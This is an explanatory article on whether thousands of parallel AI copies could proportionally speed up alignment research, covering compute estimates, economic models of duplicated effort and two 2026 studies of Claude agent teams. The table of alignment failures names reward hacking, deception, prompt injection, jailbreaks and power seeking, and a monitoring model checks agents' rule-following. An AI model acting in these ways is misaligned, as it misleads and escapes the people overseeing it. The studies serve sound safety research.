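# How far many parallel AI copies can speed up alignment research: duplicated effort, serial time and scarce compute

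## The proposal to speed up alignment research with many AI copies

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, including systems more capable than the people who supervise them. OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies that build the most advanced AI plan to hand much of this research to AI. One reason is that a human researcher takes decades to educate, while a company that has trained one AI model able to do a researcher's work can run thousands of copies of it at once. How much this would speed up the research is disputed. A thousand copies might speed it up a thousandfold, tenfold or hardly at all, depending on how often they repeat each other's work, how many steps have to wait for earlier ones, and how much computing power is left for experiments.

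In his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith worries most about a future in which AI labour massively speeds up the development of stronger AI while safety work still depends on slow and scarce humans. He thinks the humans would probably run out of time without a deliberate slowdown.

### What the copies would work on

Carlsmith divides alignment research by how people can judge its results. They can judge empirical work largely by experiment. In 2023, for example, Burns and colleagues trained a strong language model on answers from a much weaker one and measured how much of its full ability the strong model showed. The weaker model stood in for humans supervising an AI more capable than themselves. People have to judge conceptual work almost entirely by thought and argument. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue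 opposite sides of a question before a human judge, in the hope that the debate would expose false answers. Language models at the time could not argue well enough to test the idea properly, so other researchers had to assess it by reasoning.

Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Three types of automated alignment work* (2026) adds direct alignment work, which means making one AI system better aligned, for instance by preparing its training data. He thinks empirical research is the most obvious fit for current AI. Carlsmith is also more hopeful about empirical research, because people have a much better record of agreeing on experimental results than on philosophy or forecasts.

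A copy is one running instance of an AI model. Training produces a large file of numbers, the model's weights, which many computers can load to work on different problems at the same time. With more chips, a developer can run more copies, which adds parallel labour, the research effort gained from having more workers at once. A developer can also try to raise each copy's serial speed, which is how fast it thinks compared with a human researcher.

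Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) combines more copies with faster thinking in a thought experiment put to five AI researchers. Each employee of an AI company is replaced by 30 digital copies that think 30 times faster than a person, which gives the company 30 × 30 = 900 times as much cognitive labour. Replacing each employee with 900 copies at human speed would give the same total. Both arrangements would do equally well on 900 unrelated tasks, but only faster thinking shortens a chain of reasoning in which each thought builds on the last.

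### The plans of 2023 and 2026

An automated alignment researcher (AAR) is an AI agent that proposes, runs and analyses alignment experiments with little human help. The best-known proposal to build one and scale up its work is OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), in which Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever announced a new team. They wanted to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use vast amounts of compute to scale up its work to help align superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, and the team gave itself four years.

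Leike explained the reasoning to Daniel Filan in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an episode of an AI safety podcast. He said that recruiting AI scales much better than recruiting people, because you "buy more GPUs and then you have more AI" (GPUs are the chips that run AI models). He expected AI to take over one type of task after another, rather than replace employees one by one, and to get a lot of work out of it he wanted 99% or 99.9% of tasks automated. If AI does a share *a* of the tasks without using any human time, each human hour yields 1/(1 − *a*) times as much output, which is 100 times at 99% and 1,000 times at 99.9%. This assumes that only human time is scarce. Leike thought a rapid takeoff in AI capabilities was reasonably likely, and that a good way to keep up with one was to have automated researchers do "thousands of years of equivalent work" every week.

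The first automated researchers would align a more capable successor, which would then continue the work. He did not expect them to solve the whole problem themselves. They had to be useful, cheap to copy, and trustworthy enough to be given the work, but they did not have to be the best researchers that the technology allowed.

Leike is also one of the researchers behind the most explicit recent statement of the idea, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, Anthropic, April 2026). It states that thousands of automated alignment researchers (AARs) working in parallel could in principle "compress months of human research into hours". The experiment used nine AARs on a version of the problem that Burns and colleagues had studied, and they far outscored two human researchers. Wen and colleagues chose an outcome-gradable task, one whose success a program can score automatically,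 and noted that most alignment research is not like that. Anthropic's public summary, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), also states that the result does not make current models general-purpose alignment scientists.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported in *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* that it had set Claude to train models autonomously against public benchmarks of alignment failures. A month later, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have a full automated AI researcher by March 2028 and says such a system could also do alignment research.

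### How many copies a developer could run

In 2023 Lukas Finnveden, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much labour the proposal might supply. He imagined a cautious group of developers some months ahead of everyone else. When further progress would carry a serious risk of AI takeover, the group stops making its models more capable and uses all its computing power for alignment research. Finnveden asked how much research the group could do in each month of its lead.

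In a companion essay, *Before smart AI there will be many mediocre or specialized* (2023), Finnveden explained why the chips used to train a large model can afterwards run many copies of it. Bigger models need more training data as well as more computation per word, so a cluster that can process all that data in a year has enough computing power to run a great many copies. He estimated that a quarter of the world's AI chips as of early 2023, running for a year, could train a model of about 11 trillion parameters. The same chips could then generate about 23 million tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, enough for 460,000 copies at 50 tokens a second each.

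Next he needed an exchange rate between tokens and human work. Finnveden assumed that 100 tokens would advance alignment as much as one second of a researcher's time, with ten copies contributing ten tokens each. He admitted that he had more or less made the number up. The rest is arithmetic:

- A copy writes 50 tokens a second and needs only ten for its share of a researcher-second, so a group of ten copies works at five times human speed.
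- The group works 24 hours a day and a person works eight, which brings its pace to 15 months of research per calendar month.
- All the copies together produce 23 million ÷ 100 = 230,000 researcher-seconds every second. Finnveden divided this by 15 and got about 15,000 researchers.

Hence his result: each month of lead is worth 15,000 human researchers working for 15 months.

The last division is wrong. The 15 includes the threefold gain from working round the clock but the 230,000 does not, so dividing removes a gain that was never in the total. Counting copies avoids the problem. One researcher-equivalent is ten copies at 50 tokens a second, or 500 tokens a second, and 23 million ÷ 500 = 46,000. On Finnveden's assumptions, a month of lead therefore gives 46,000 researchers working for 15 months. That is 690,000 researcher-months in one calendar month, or about 13,000 years of work a week,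 which fits Leike's "thousands".

A factor of three is small compared with the uncertainty in the exchange rate. The total also rises quickly with bigger training runs. If developers use 1,000 times as much computation, the model and its training data each grow by the square root of 1,000, or about 32 times. If they also finish the run in four months instead of twelve, they need three times as many chips. Together, these changes allow roughly 100 times as many copies.

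Later estimates use data from real companies. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2025, estimated how many people's work GPT-5 could do, counting only tasks within its abilities. Epoch used OpenAI's chips and traffic to put the model's output at about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, which would imply 80 million workers. But in tests by the evaluation group METR, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, which implies 2.4 to 24 million workers over an eight-hour day. Combining the two methods, Epoch estimated a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

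Finnveden's invented exchange rate of 100 tokens a second, or 360,000 an hour, is well inside the range that Epoch took from METR's tasks. Those tasks are software jobs such as debugging a program, though, and nobody has measured the equivalent rate for alignment research.

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025 and split its computing power that year about evenly between serving users and research. The earlier estimate used 1.1 million chips. Scaling the 7 million in proportion gives about 13 million. Nearly all of that capacity serves customers, but 1% of it would still be 130,000 workers, compared with the roughly 10,000 people Epoch estimates work at all the frontier AI companies combined. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario published in 2025, puts more weight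 on speed. In its scenario, a leading company uses 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies by the end of 2027, each thinking 50 times faster than a human.

These figures could still be far too high for the period that matters most. AI systems can do better on hard problems by using more computation on each one. If they first match top researchers this way, each researcher-equivalent will need a large share of the chips, so fewer can run at the start.

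### From many copies to a proportional speed-up

Even on the low estimates, a developer could field far more AI researchers than there are human ones. To get from there to the claim that a thousand times the researchers need a thousandth of the time, one has to grant five premises:

1. A copy, or some known number of copies, can do what a human alignment researcher does.
2. The copies' efforts do not duplicate one another.
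3. The work divides into parts that copies can do at the same time.
4. Experiments keep up with the copies that order them.
5. Someone, human or AI, can check the results and combine them.

More copies can make up for some shortfalls in quality. If it takes ten copies to match one researcher, the developer can run ten times as many and lose only a constant factor, as in Finnveden's calculation. But more copies don't help with a part of the job that no copy can do, and Epoch points out that current AI fails at many tasks however much computation it uses.

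The other premises tend to become harder to meet as the number of copies grows. Nine agents with nine different starting points can easily avoid duplicating each other's work, but 9,000 would find it much harder. Waiting for experiments can also limit the speedup. In the study by Wen and colleagues, nine agents worked for 800 hours in total. If that work divided perfectly, 2,000 agents would finish it in 24 minutes, but a single fine-tuning run could take up to two hours, and an agent might need the result of one run before designing the next. This does not refute "months into hours", which leaves time for a few runs one after another, but going from hundreds of agents to thousands would gain less than the arithmetic suggests.

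Some steps in Leike's plan also have to happen one after another. Each generation of automated researchers helps to align the next, and he told Filan that large training runs usually take a few months. On checking, Finnveden himself warned that if the method relies on human supervisors, the gains could be dramatically smaller because those supervisors are too slow or too few.

Much of the disagreement about the proposal comes from using "faster" to mean three different things. It can mean more output, such as code, experiments and hours of work. It can mean more progress towards a solution; two copies that run the same experiment produce twice the output of one copy but no more progress. Or it can mean a speed-up in the strict sense, which is the calendar time a piece of research takes now divided by the calendar time it takes after the change.

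In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. The number of experiments per active experimenter had reached a record, though the company's computing power had also grown. OpenAI wrote that overall progress would probably lag behind such measures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate take up more and more of the researchers' effort.

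Running many AI copies in parallel can greatly increase the number of alignment problems solved each year without shortening the time any one problem takes. Suppose a laboratory solves one alignment problem a year, then assigns a separate team of copies to each of a hundred problems, with every team working at the old pace. It now solves a hundred problems a year, but each still takes a year. A field with many separate questions would benefit greatly, but a developer who needs the answer to one particular question before it can safely train its next model would wait as long as before.

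## Duplicated effort: why twice the researchers make less than twice the progress

A company that wants to make twice as many computer chips can build a second, identical factory and hire an equal number of equally skilled workers. It does not need a second chip design, because any number of factories can use the same design at once, while a machine can be used in only one factory at a time. The economist Charles Jones (2004) uses this example in *Growth and Ideas* to show how ideas differ from machines and workers.

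Discovering an idea a second time adds little. If two laboratories each find the same way to stop a model from deceiving its users, the field has one method, whereas two factories that each make a million identical chips give their company two million chips to sell. The second laboratory confirms the first one's result, but that is usually worth much less than a new method.

How often this happens depends on how crowded the field is. Suppose 100 ideas are within reach, all equally easy to find, and each researcher finds one of them at random in a year. A hundred researchers will find about 63 different ideas, because some will find the same one. Two hundred will find about 87, so doubling the researchers brings only 37% more ideas. If 10,000 ideas were within reach, researchers would rarely find the same one, and going from one hundred to two hundred would almost double the ideas found. A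 developer that suddenly adds thousands of copies to a small field could move it from the uncrowded case to the crowded one.

### The production function for ideas

Economists describe this with a formula that goes back to Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. Many growth models of the time predicted that a larger research effort would make an economy grow faster, and Jones argued that the record of industrialized countries did not fit them. His modified version, leaving out computing power and other equipment, is:

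progress = θ × A^φ × L^λ

- *Progress* is the number of new ideas that the field produces in a short period, such as a year.
- *A* is the stock of ideas that the field already has.
- *L* is the number of researchers at work.
- θ (theta) is a constant that sets the overall productivity of the field.
- λ (lambda) is the duplication parameter. At λ = 1, doubling the researchers doubles the progress made at that moment. Jones expects a value below 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work.
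- φ (phi) is the difficulty parameter, which captures how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. Past discoveries can make researchers more productive, which Jones calls standing on shoulders. Researchers may also find the easiest ideas first, as in a pond where each fish caught makes the next one harder to catch. φ is positive if the first effect is stronger and negative if the second is.

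λ is about people working at the same time, and φ is about what happens as knowledge builds up. Twenty researchers working for one year put in as much labour as one researcher working for twenty. At λ = 0.5, the twenty get only about 4.5 times as far in their year as one researcher would, because they get in each other's way. The lone researcher duplicates nobody's work, but if φ is negative each new idea takes longer to find than the last.

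For a fixed goal and a constant number of researchers, the speed-up depends only on λ. To see this, put everything that involves *A* on one side of the formula:

dA / A^φ = θ × L^λ × dt

Here dA is a small gain in knowledge and dt is the time it takes. Adding up the left side, from what the field knows today to what it needs to know, gives a fixed total *W*. Adding up the right side gives θ × L^λ × *T*, where *T* is the calendar time needed. So *T* = *W* / (θ × L^λ), and *N* times as many researchers reach the goal N^λ times as fast. φ affects *W*, and therefore *T*, but *W* doesn't depend on the number of researchers.

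A thousand times the labour therefore speeds up research by a factor of about 32 (1,000^0.5) at λ = 0.5 and about 178 at λ = 0.75. Work that would take today's researchers ten years would take about four months in the first case and three weeks in the second. A thousandfold speed-up would take a million times the labour at λ = 0.5, or 10,000 times at λ = 0.75.

φ matters more for the question of how much a field would discover in a given period. With 32 times the progress, the field would get as far in one year as its original staff would have got in 32, but if φ is negative those 32 years would bring less than 32 times as many ideas as the first of them.

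Labour is the only input in the formula. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) replaces *L* with a combination of labour and computing power, which can further lower the return to extra copies.

### Published estimates of λ and φ

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020). They defined research productivity as a field's rate of improvement divided by its number of researchers, which they counted by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then. Across the US economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the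 1930s and research productivity has fallen 41-fold.

Bloom and colleagues report these declines as β, which equals 1 − φ. β is 3.4 for the US economy and 0.2 for chips, so φ is −2.4 and 0.8 respectively. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* disputes this explanation, arguing that ideas may instead have become harder to sell.

Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 instead of estimating it, and noted that economists had reached no consensus on its value. One reason they chose 1 was that wages already account for some of the crowding. If a field hires its best people first, later recruits are less talented and earn less, so each adds less to research effort when it is measured by spending. They also expected λ to be lower when research doubles within a year than when it grows gradually. When they repeated the analysis with λ = 0.75, research productivity in the US economy fell by 4.1%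 a year instead of 5.3%. They only wanted to know whether productivity was falling, and it fell in both cases.

Other economists have estimated λ directly, typically by relating countries' patents or productivity to their research effort and existing knowledge. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists estimates from 0.10 to 0.85, most below 0.5. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined the published results statistically and found an average of about 0.2. At that value, a thousand times the labour would make research only four times faster. They also found some evidence of publication bias, where journals are more likely to publish some results than others. Studies that measured research effort by labour tended to get higher values.

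The same two economists, Neves and Sequeira, had already combined the estimates of φ in *Spillovers in the production of knowledge* (2018). They found an average slightly below 1, far above the −2.4 that Bloom and colleagues' figure implies. Some of the gap probably comes from what each study counts as an idea. A country can file many more patents each year while its productivity grows no faster. Neves and Sequeira found lower values of φ in studies that did not use the stock of patents to measure knowledge.

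There is also a statistical reason why estimates of λ are so poor. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, tried to estimate λ and β from US data for 1948 to 2014, when productivity grew by about 1.4% a year and research effort by about 5.2%. When both grow steadily, the data can determine only the ratio of λ to β, here about 0.27. A λ of 1 with a β of 3.7 fits as well as a λ of 0.5 with a β of 1.8. Telling these apart requires periods when research effort jumped or fell while the stock of ideas did not. But the two series have a correlation of 0.974, so 67 years of data carry about as much information on λ as three independent observations. The best fit was λ = 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out λ = 0, which would mean that measured research effort had no effect on productivity.

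Erdil and colleagues got a more precise result for Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test proposed changes on a shared platform. They measured research effort by the number of tests a day, and output by the reduction over time in the computation the program needed to play at a given strength. Research effort and progress were much less closely correlated than in the US data, and the estimate was λ = 0.39, with a standard error of 0.08. At that value, a thousand times the effort gives about 15 times the progress.

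The Stockfish estimate is probably the closest of these to what automated alignment researchers do now, because its developers propose many changes to a piece of software and a program scores them. But the estimate's input is a count of tests, so it measures experiments as much as labour. Developers may also run more tests when they have promising ideas, and Erdil and colleagues had no way to correct for this.

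They also estimated λ for computer vision, reinforcement learning and two other areas of software, but for these they had only an average rate of progress over many years. The central estimates ranged from about 1.3 to 2.1, but the 90% interval for computer vision ran from 0.29 to 6.0. These results depend heavily on the assumptions behind them and are weak evidence about λ.

Most work on AI software focuses on the ratio of λ to β, because it helps determine whether AI that improves AI would make progress accelerate without limit. Researchers can estimate this ratio from steady growth. A speed-up in calendar time depends on λ alone, which is much harder to estimate.

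Forecasters of AI progress have had to choose a value anyway. The forecasting model in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the group behind AI 2027, uses an exponent of about 0.5 for adding more coders in parallel. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* is a thought experiment that compares AI companies of different sizes. Its numbers roughly match an exponent that falls as a company grows, from 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 employees to 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000. The second step multiplies the staff by 50 but their output by only about 3.2. A falling exponent fits the example of the 100 ideas, in which each extra researcher is more likely than the last to repeat somebody's work.

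| λ | Where the value comes from | Progress from 1,000 times the labour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | Average of published estimates | 4 times |
| 0.39 | Stockfish chess program | 15 times |
| 0.5 | Forecasters' assumption for coding | 32 times |
| 0.75 | Bloom and colleagues' alternative assumption | 178 times |
| 1 | No duplication | 1,000 times |

None of these values comes from alignment research.

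### Diminishing returns when everyone has a different idea

Adding researchers can bring diminishing returns even if no two of them ever have the same idea. Suppose each member of a team proposes a method for detecting deception in a model, and the team tests them all and uses the best. If the quality of each proposal is drawn independently from the same normal distribution, the best of 10 proposals will on average be 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 will be 2.5 above, and the best of 1,000 will be 3.2 above.

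Going from one researcher to ten improves the best proposal by 1.5 standard deviations, but going from 100 to 1,000 improves it by only 0.7. The team has no use for the other 999 proposals once it has the best one, even though they are not duplicates.

This result is rather pessimistic because a bell curve makes extremely good ideas very rare. In some fields, a few ideas are worth hundreds of times as much as a typical one. If the chance of finding an idea worth more than *x* falls in proportion to 1/*x*², the expected value of the best idea grows roughly with the square root of the number of attempts, which is the same as λ = 0.5. The best of a thousand attempts would then be worth about 28 times as much as a single attempt, on average. The bell curve probably better describes adjusting a known method to get a higher score, while the 1/*x*² distribution may better describe finding a new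 approach.

Copies of one model probably aren't independent, because they have the same weights and learned from the same data. They are likely to find the same approaches promising and to overlook the same alternatives. Statisticians measure this similarity with a correlation, *r*, which is 0 if knowing the quality of one copy's proposal doesn't help you predict the quality of another's, and 1 if all the proposals have the same quality.

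One can split the quality of each proposal into a part that all the copies share and a part specific to each copy. If the total variance is 1, the shared part has variance *r* and the individual part has variance 1 − *r*. The shared part is the same whichever proposal the team picks, so picking the best one helps only with the individual part. That part has a standard deviation of √(1 − *r*), so the expected gain from picking the best is √(1 − *r*) times what it would be for independent proposals.

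At *r* = 0.75, √(1 − *r*) is 0.5 and the gain halves:

| Number of copies | Expected best, independent | Expected best, *r* = 0.75 | Independent researchers who would do as well |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.8 | about 3 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.25 | about 6 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.6 | about 12 |

So a hundred such copies do about as well as six independent researchers, and a thousand do about as well as twelve. The 0.75 is only an illustration, and the results would vary a lot from one problem to the next. When the copies' shared view of a problem is good, nearly all of them do well, and when it is bad, even a thousand copies may all go in the wrong direction. Copies that check each other's work could also make the same mistakes.

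By the same calculation, at *r* = 0.75, raising the average quality of each copy's proposals by about 0.4 standard deviations helps as much as going from 100 copies to 1,000. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* makes the related point that automation can speed up research by making each instance of the AI more intelligent, as well as by adding instances.

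### Why copies might duplicate less than people, or more

A developer can make copies differ by giving each one a different research direction, background reading or starting method, as Wen and colleagues did with their nine agents. Agents without such guidance tend to converge on similar ideas. If the guidance lowered the correlation from 0.75 to 0.25, the best of 100 copies would rise from 1.25 to about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean. The 100 copies would then do as well as about 40 independent researchers instead of six.

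But having copies pursue different directions can also make the average attempt worse. Copies converge partly because some directions look better than others, and a developer that wants a hundred different directions has to include some that look bad. In this example, the change is no longer worth making if it lowers the average quality of proposals by more than about 0.9 standard deviations.

Copies can also share their findings immediately. Human researchers often duplicate work because they can't see what others are doing. Competing companies keep their results secret and race for the same patents, and failed experiments often go unpublished. Copies inside one company could record every result, including failures, in a log that the others read before they start. They could also list their planned experiments so that two copies don't run the same one. Epoch AI adds that AI models, unlike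 human researchers, will presumably not be tempted to leave and start a competitor.

Sharing results among copies would remove much of the accidental duplication, so a λ estimated from competing firms is probably too low for a single well-organized developer. It would not help with diminishing returns in the search for the best method. It may also make proposals more alike, since a copy that has just read about a promising result is likely to try something similar. A developer might do better to let groups of copies work separately for a while before they compare results.

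Human estimates may also not apply to AI copies for reasons unrelated to organization. A growing field eventually has to hire less able people, and this looks like crowding in studies that count every researcher equally. The thousandth copy is as able as the first, so this part of the penalty disappears. Some economists have considered values of λ above 1, because researchers in a larger network can learn from more people. On the other hand, human researchers studied in different places, read different books and disagree about what is worth trying. Copies start out with much less of this variety, so they could crowd each other more than people do.

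A thousandfold increase in research effort is also far outside the data. US research effort grew by about 5% a year, and at that rate the increase would take more than 130 years. A developer with enough chips could make it within weeks. The formula also has no upper limit. With any λ above zero, it implies that enough copies could finish any project in a minute. The economist Philip Trammell has proposed adding a ceiling on how many researchers can work usefully at once.

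A more optimistic argument is that AI research could speed itself up enough to overcome diminishing returns. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a growth model in which progress in one sector makes research in others more productive and the extra output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors led to explosive growth within six years.

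Alignment research would probably benefit from such a loop while contributing little to it. A more efficient algorithm lets a developer run more copies on the same chips, and those copies can look for the next algorithm. A better way to detect deception does not directly provide more copies, though it might let the developer trust them with more of the work. The loop would give alignment more labour, but it would also bring forward the more capable systems that the developer has to align.

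The loss from duplication also depends on how many problems the copies work on. Suppose one researcher is working on each of ten alignment problems, and a developer can add copies equivalent to a thousand researchers. At λ = 0.39, the value for Stockfish, putting all the copies on one problem would solve it about 15 times faster. Splitting them evenly, with a hundred on each problem, would solve all ten about six times faster, or 60 times one researcher's progress in total. This split produces four times as much research, but each answer takes two and a half times as long.

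## What teams of parallel AI agents have achieved on alignment problems

In 2026, Anthropic published two studies in which small teams of Claude agents worked in parallel on alignment problems. These studies are the closest thing to direct evidence on how alignment research responds to more copies. The agents did well in both and cost little. But the researchers never gave the same task to teams of different sizes, so the studies don't show how much faster 50 or 5,000 agents would be than the five or nine in these teams.

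### Nine agents on the weak-to-strong problem

Wen and colleagues asked how to train a strong model when the only supervisor is a weaker one. Their weak model, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, has about an eighth as many parameters as their strong model, Qwen3-4B-Base. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer.

They scored each method by its performance gap recovered (PGR), a measure that Burns and colleagues introduced. As EleutherAI, a research group that has run similar experiments, explains, it compares three models:

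- The *weak supervisor* is the small model, which learns the task from correct answers and then labels new examples.
- The *strong student* is the large model, which learns only from the small model's labels.
- The *strong ceiling* is another copy of the large model, which learns from correct answers.

PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling's score − supervisor's score)

If the supervisor gets 60% of the answers right, the student 75% and the ceiling 80%, the PGR is 15/20 = 0.75. The PGR is 0 if the student matches its supervisor and 1 if it matches the ceiling.

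Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem. Each copy had an isolated workspace, and all nine shared a forum for findings and a store of code. They could send predictions to a server, which returned the PGR. Within five days and 800 agent-hours, their best method reached 0.97. The run cost about $18,000 in model usage and computing, or $22 per agent-hour.

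The comparison somewhat favors the agents. The two humans tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. Assuming eight-hour days, the humans worked 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked and picked their best method on the same test that produced its final score, so 0.97 is probably a little too high. It is still a large improvement on a problem the authors had found difficult, and the agents succeeded with several approaches the authors had expected to fail.

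One of these approaches scored 0.75. It checks how well each weak label fits the strong model's internal representation of the example, and trains only on the half that fit best. Another scored 0.78. It estimates how often the weak supervisor is wrong on each kind of question, and combines this with the strong model's own prediction to correct the labels before training.

### Starting directions and the narrowing of ideas

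Each of the nine agents started from a deliberately vague suggestion, such as using tools that examine a model's internal workings or giving some training examples more weight than others. Wen and colleagues also ran a team of nine agents without suggestions. That team progressed more slowly and finished with a lower score, though according to Anthropic it still reached almost three times the human score, which means a PGR a little under 0.7.

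To see why, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, such as data filtering or combining several models. They then calculated the Shannon entropy of the families the agents were working on at each point in the run. Entropy, a measure of variety, is 0 bits if all nine agents are working on the same family and about 3.2 bits if each is working on a different one. The agents without suggestions soon concentrated on a few families, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers, while the agents with suggestions continued to work on a variety of families.

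More detailed guidance worked less well than vague directions. In earlier development runs, the researchers had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance and gave them to the agents. The ideas again clustered around self-training, many of the plausible ones failed, and progress was much slower. Requiring the agents to follow a fixed sequence of steps also hurt, because they went straight to full training runs when a small test would have shown that an idea was wrong. These observations come from development, not from full experiments.

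### Whether the methods worked elsewhere

Wen and colleagues tested two of the agents' methods on two new tasks, judging whether answers to mathematics problems were correct and judging whether code was correct. They could adjust settings but not change the methods. Anthropic reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, the latter about twice the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but did worse on code than using no method. It relied on the strong model's guesses before any training, which were much less accurate for code.

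The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, and it improved the score by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the label-correcting method that had scored 0.78. The method needs the strong model to have a clear preference between two answers before training, and on production data that preference was too weak to correct many labels. The researchers tried only one simple way of extracting the preference, so a better one might have worked. But they also concluded that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the specific models and data the agents used to develop them.

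### Five agents on each of ten alignment failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), chose ten kinds of misbehaviour that public benchmarks already measure. They assigned a team of five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 to each one. Four other agents first surveyed the published research, and then each copy repeated the same loop:

1. It reads the survey and the team's results so far, picks a method and writes a short paper describing it.
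2. A monitoring model checks that the code matches the paper and follows the rules, which forbid training on benchmark data or copying answers from a stronger model.
3. The copy trains a small open model for about 30 minutes on one Nvidia H200 chip.
4. A separate program scores the trained model, and the copy posts the result to a forum that the whole team can read.

Each team worked until it stopped improving, for up to 48 hours. Across all runs, the agents proposed 1,601 methods. Training each one for 30 minutes would take about 800 chip-hours.

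The score on each benchmark is how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closes, as a percentage. The team's overall score is the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks. With two benchmarks, a method that closes 80% of the gap on one and 20% on the other would score √(0.8 × 0.2) = 40%. A method that fails to improve on one benchmark scores zero overall.

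| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed by the best method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward hacking | Pursues a stand-in for the goal instead of what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says things it knows are false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
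| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information when it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

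The gains carried over better than those in the April study. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The trained models did better on almost every failure in Petri, an automated audit in which another AI model invents scenarios to provoke the misbehaviour.

The gains in the table may be larger than they would be for a typical model, because Chen and colleagues matched each failure to a model that had plenty of room to improve on it. They rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities, but their test could only detect drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. A later version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment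 Failures*, drops "reliably" from the title and describes general ability as "largely" preserved.

### The comparison with 28 human researchers

For a human baseline, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people who had worked in technical AI safety for at least a year and had published on at least one of the failures. The participants spent up to eight hours on each idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, scoring 67% against 10% on jailbreaks and 26% against 12% on sycophancy. The agent teams took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the best human idea, and 14.5 hours in the slowest case.

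The humans wrote down methods for Chen and colleagues to implement and could not revise them after seeing the results, while each team of agents tested roughly 150 methods and learned from the results. The number of attempts alone is a large advantage. If all the proposals came from the same bell curve, the best of 150 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, compared with about 1.35 for the best of seven, the most human ideas that any failure received. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result not as a direct contest but as support for a division of labour in which humans choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and humans refine what the agents find.

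The difference in cost is harder to dismiss. Each agent's model usage cost about $4 an hour, so five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $130. Eight hours of a human researcher's time cost $1,200 at the study's rate of $150 an hour. Neither figure includes the cost of the chips that trained the models.

For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both centered on training the model to give the same answer under pressure as without it. The agents' version added pairs of examples that differed only in whether a planted statement was true, so that the model would learn to correct false statements without contradicting true ones.

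### Convergence on one method per failure

The agents in the August study also tended to propose similar methods. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the published research on each failure, which the agents had all read. But on jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty, the agents switched from supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers, to preference optimization when it started to score better.

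Convergence does the most harm when the agents settle on the wrong kind of method. In one experiment on sycophancy, agents could use only supervised fine-tuning, but could construct whatever training data they liked. Their best method closed 4.5% of the gap, compared with 26.4% in the unrestricted run, even though the restricted team proposed more methods than any other. Allowing one more technique, which trains a model to match the output probabilities of a frozen copy of itself, raised the result to 18.7%. Each figure comes from a single run, but a fourfold difference from one extra technique suggests that a thousand copies using the wrong kind of method could do worse than five using the right kind.

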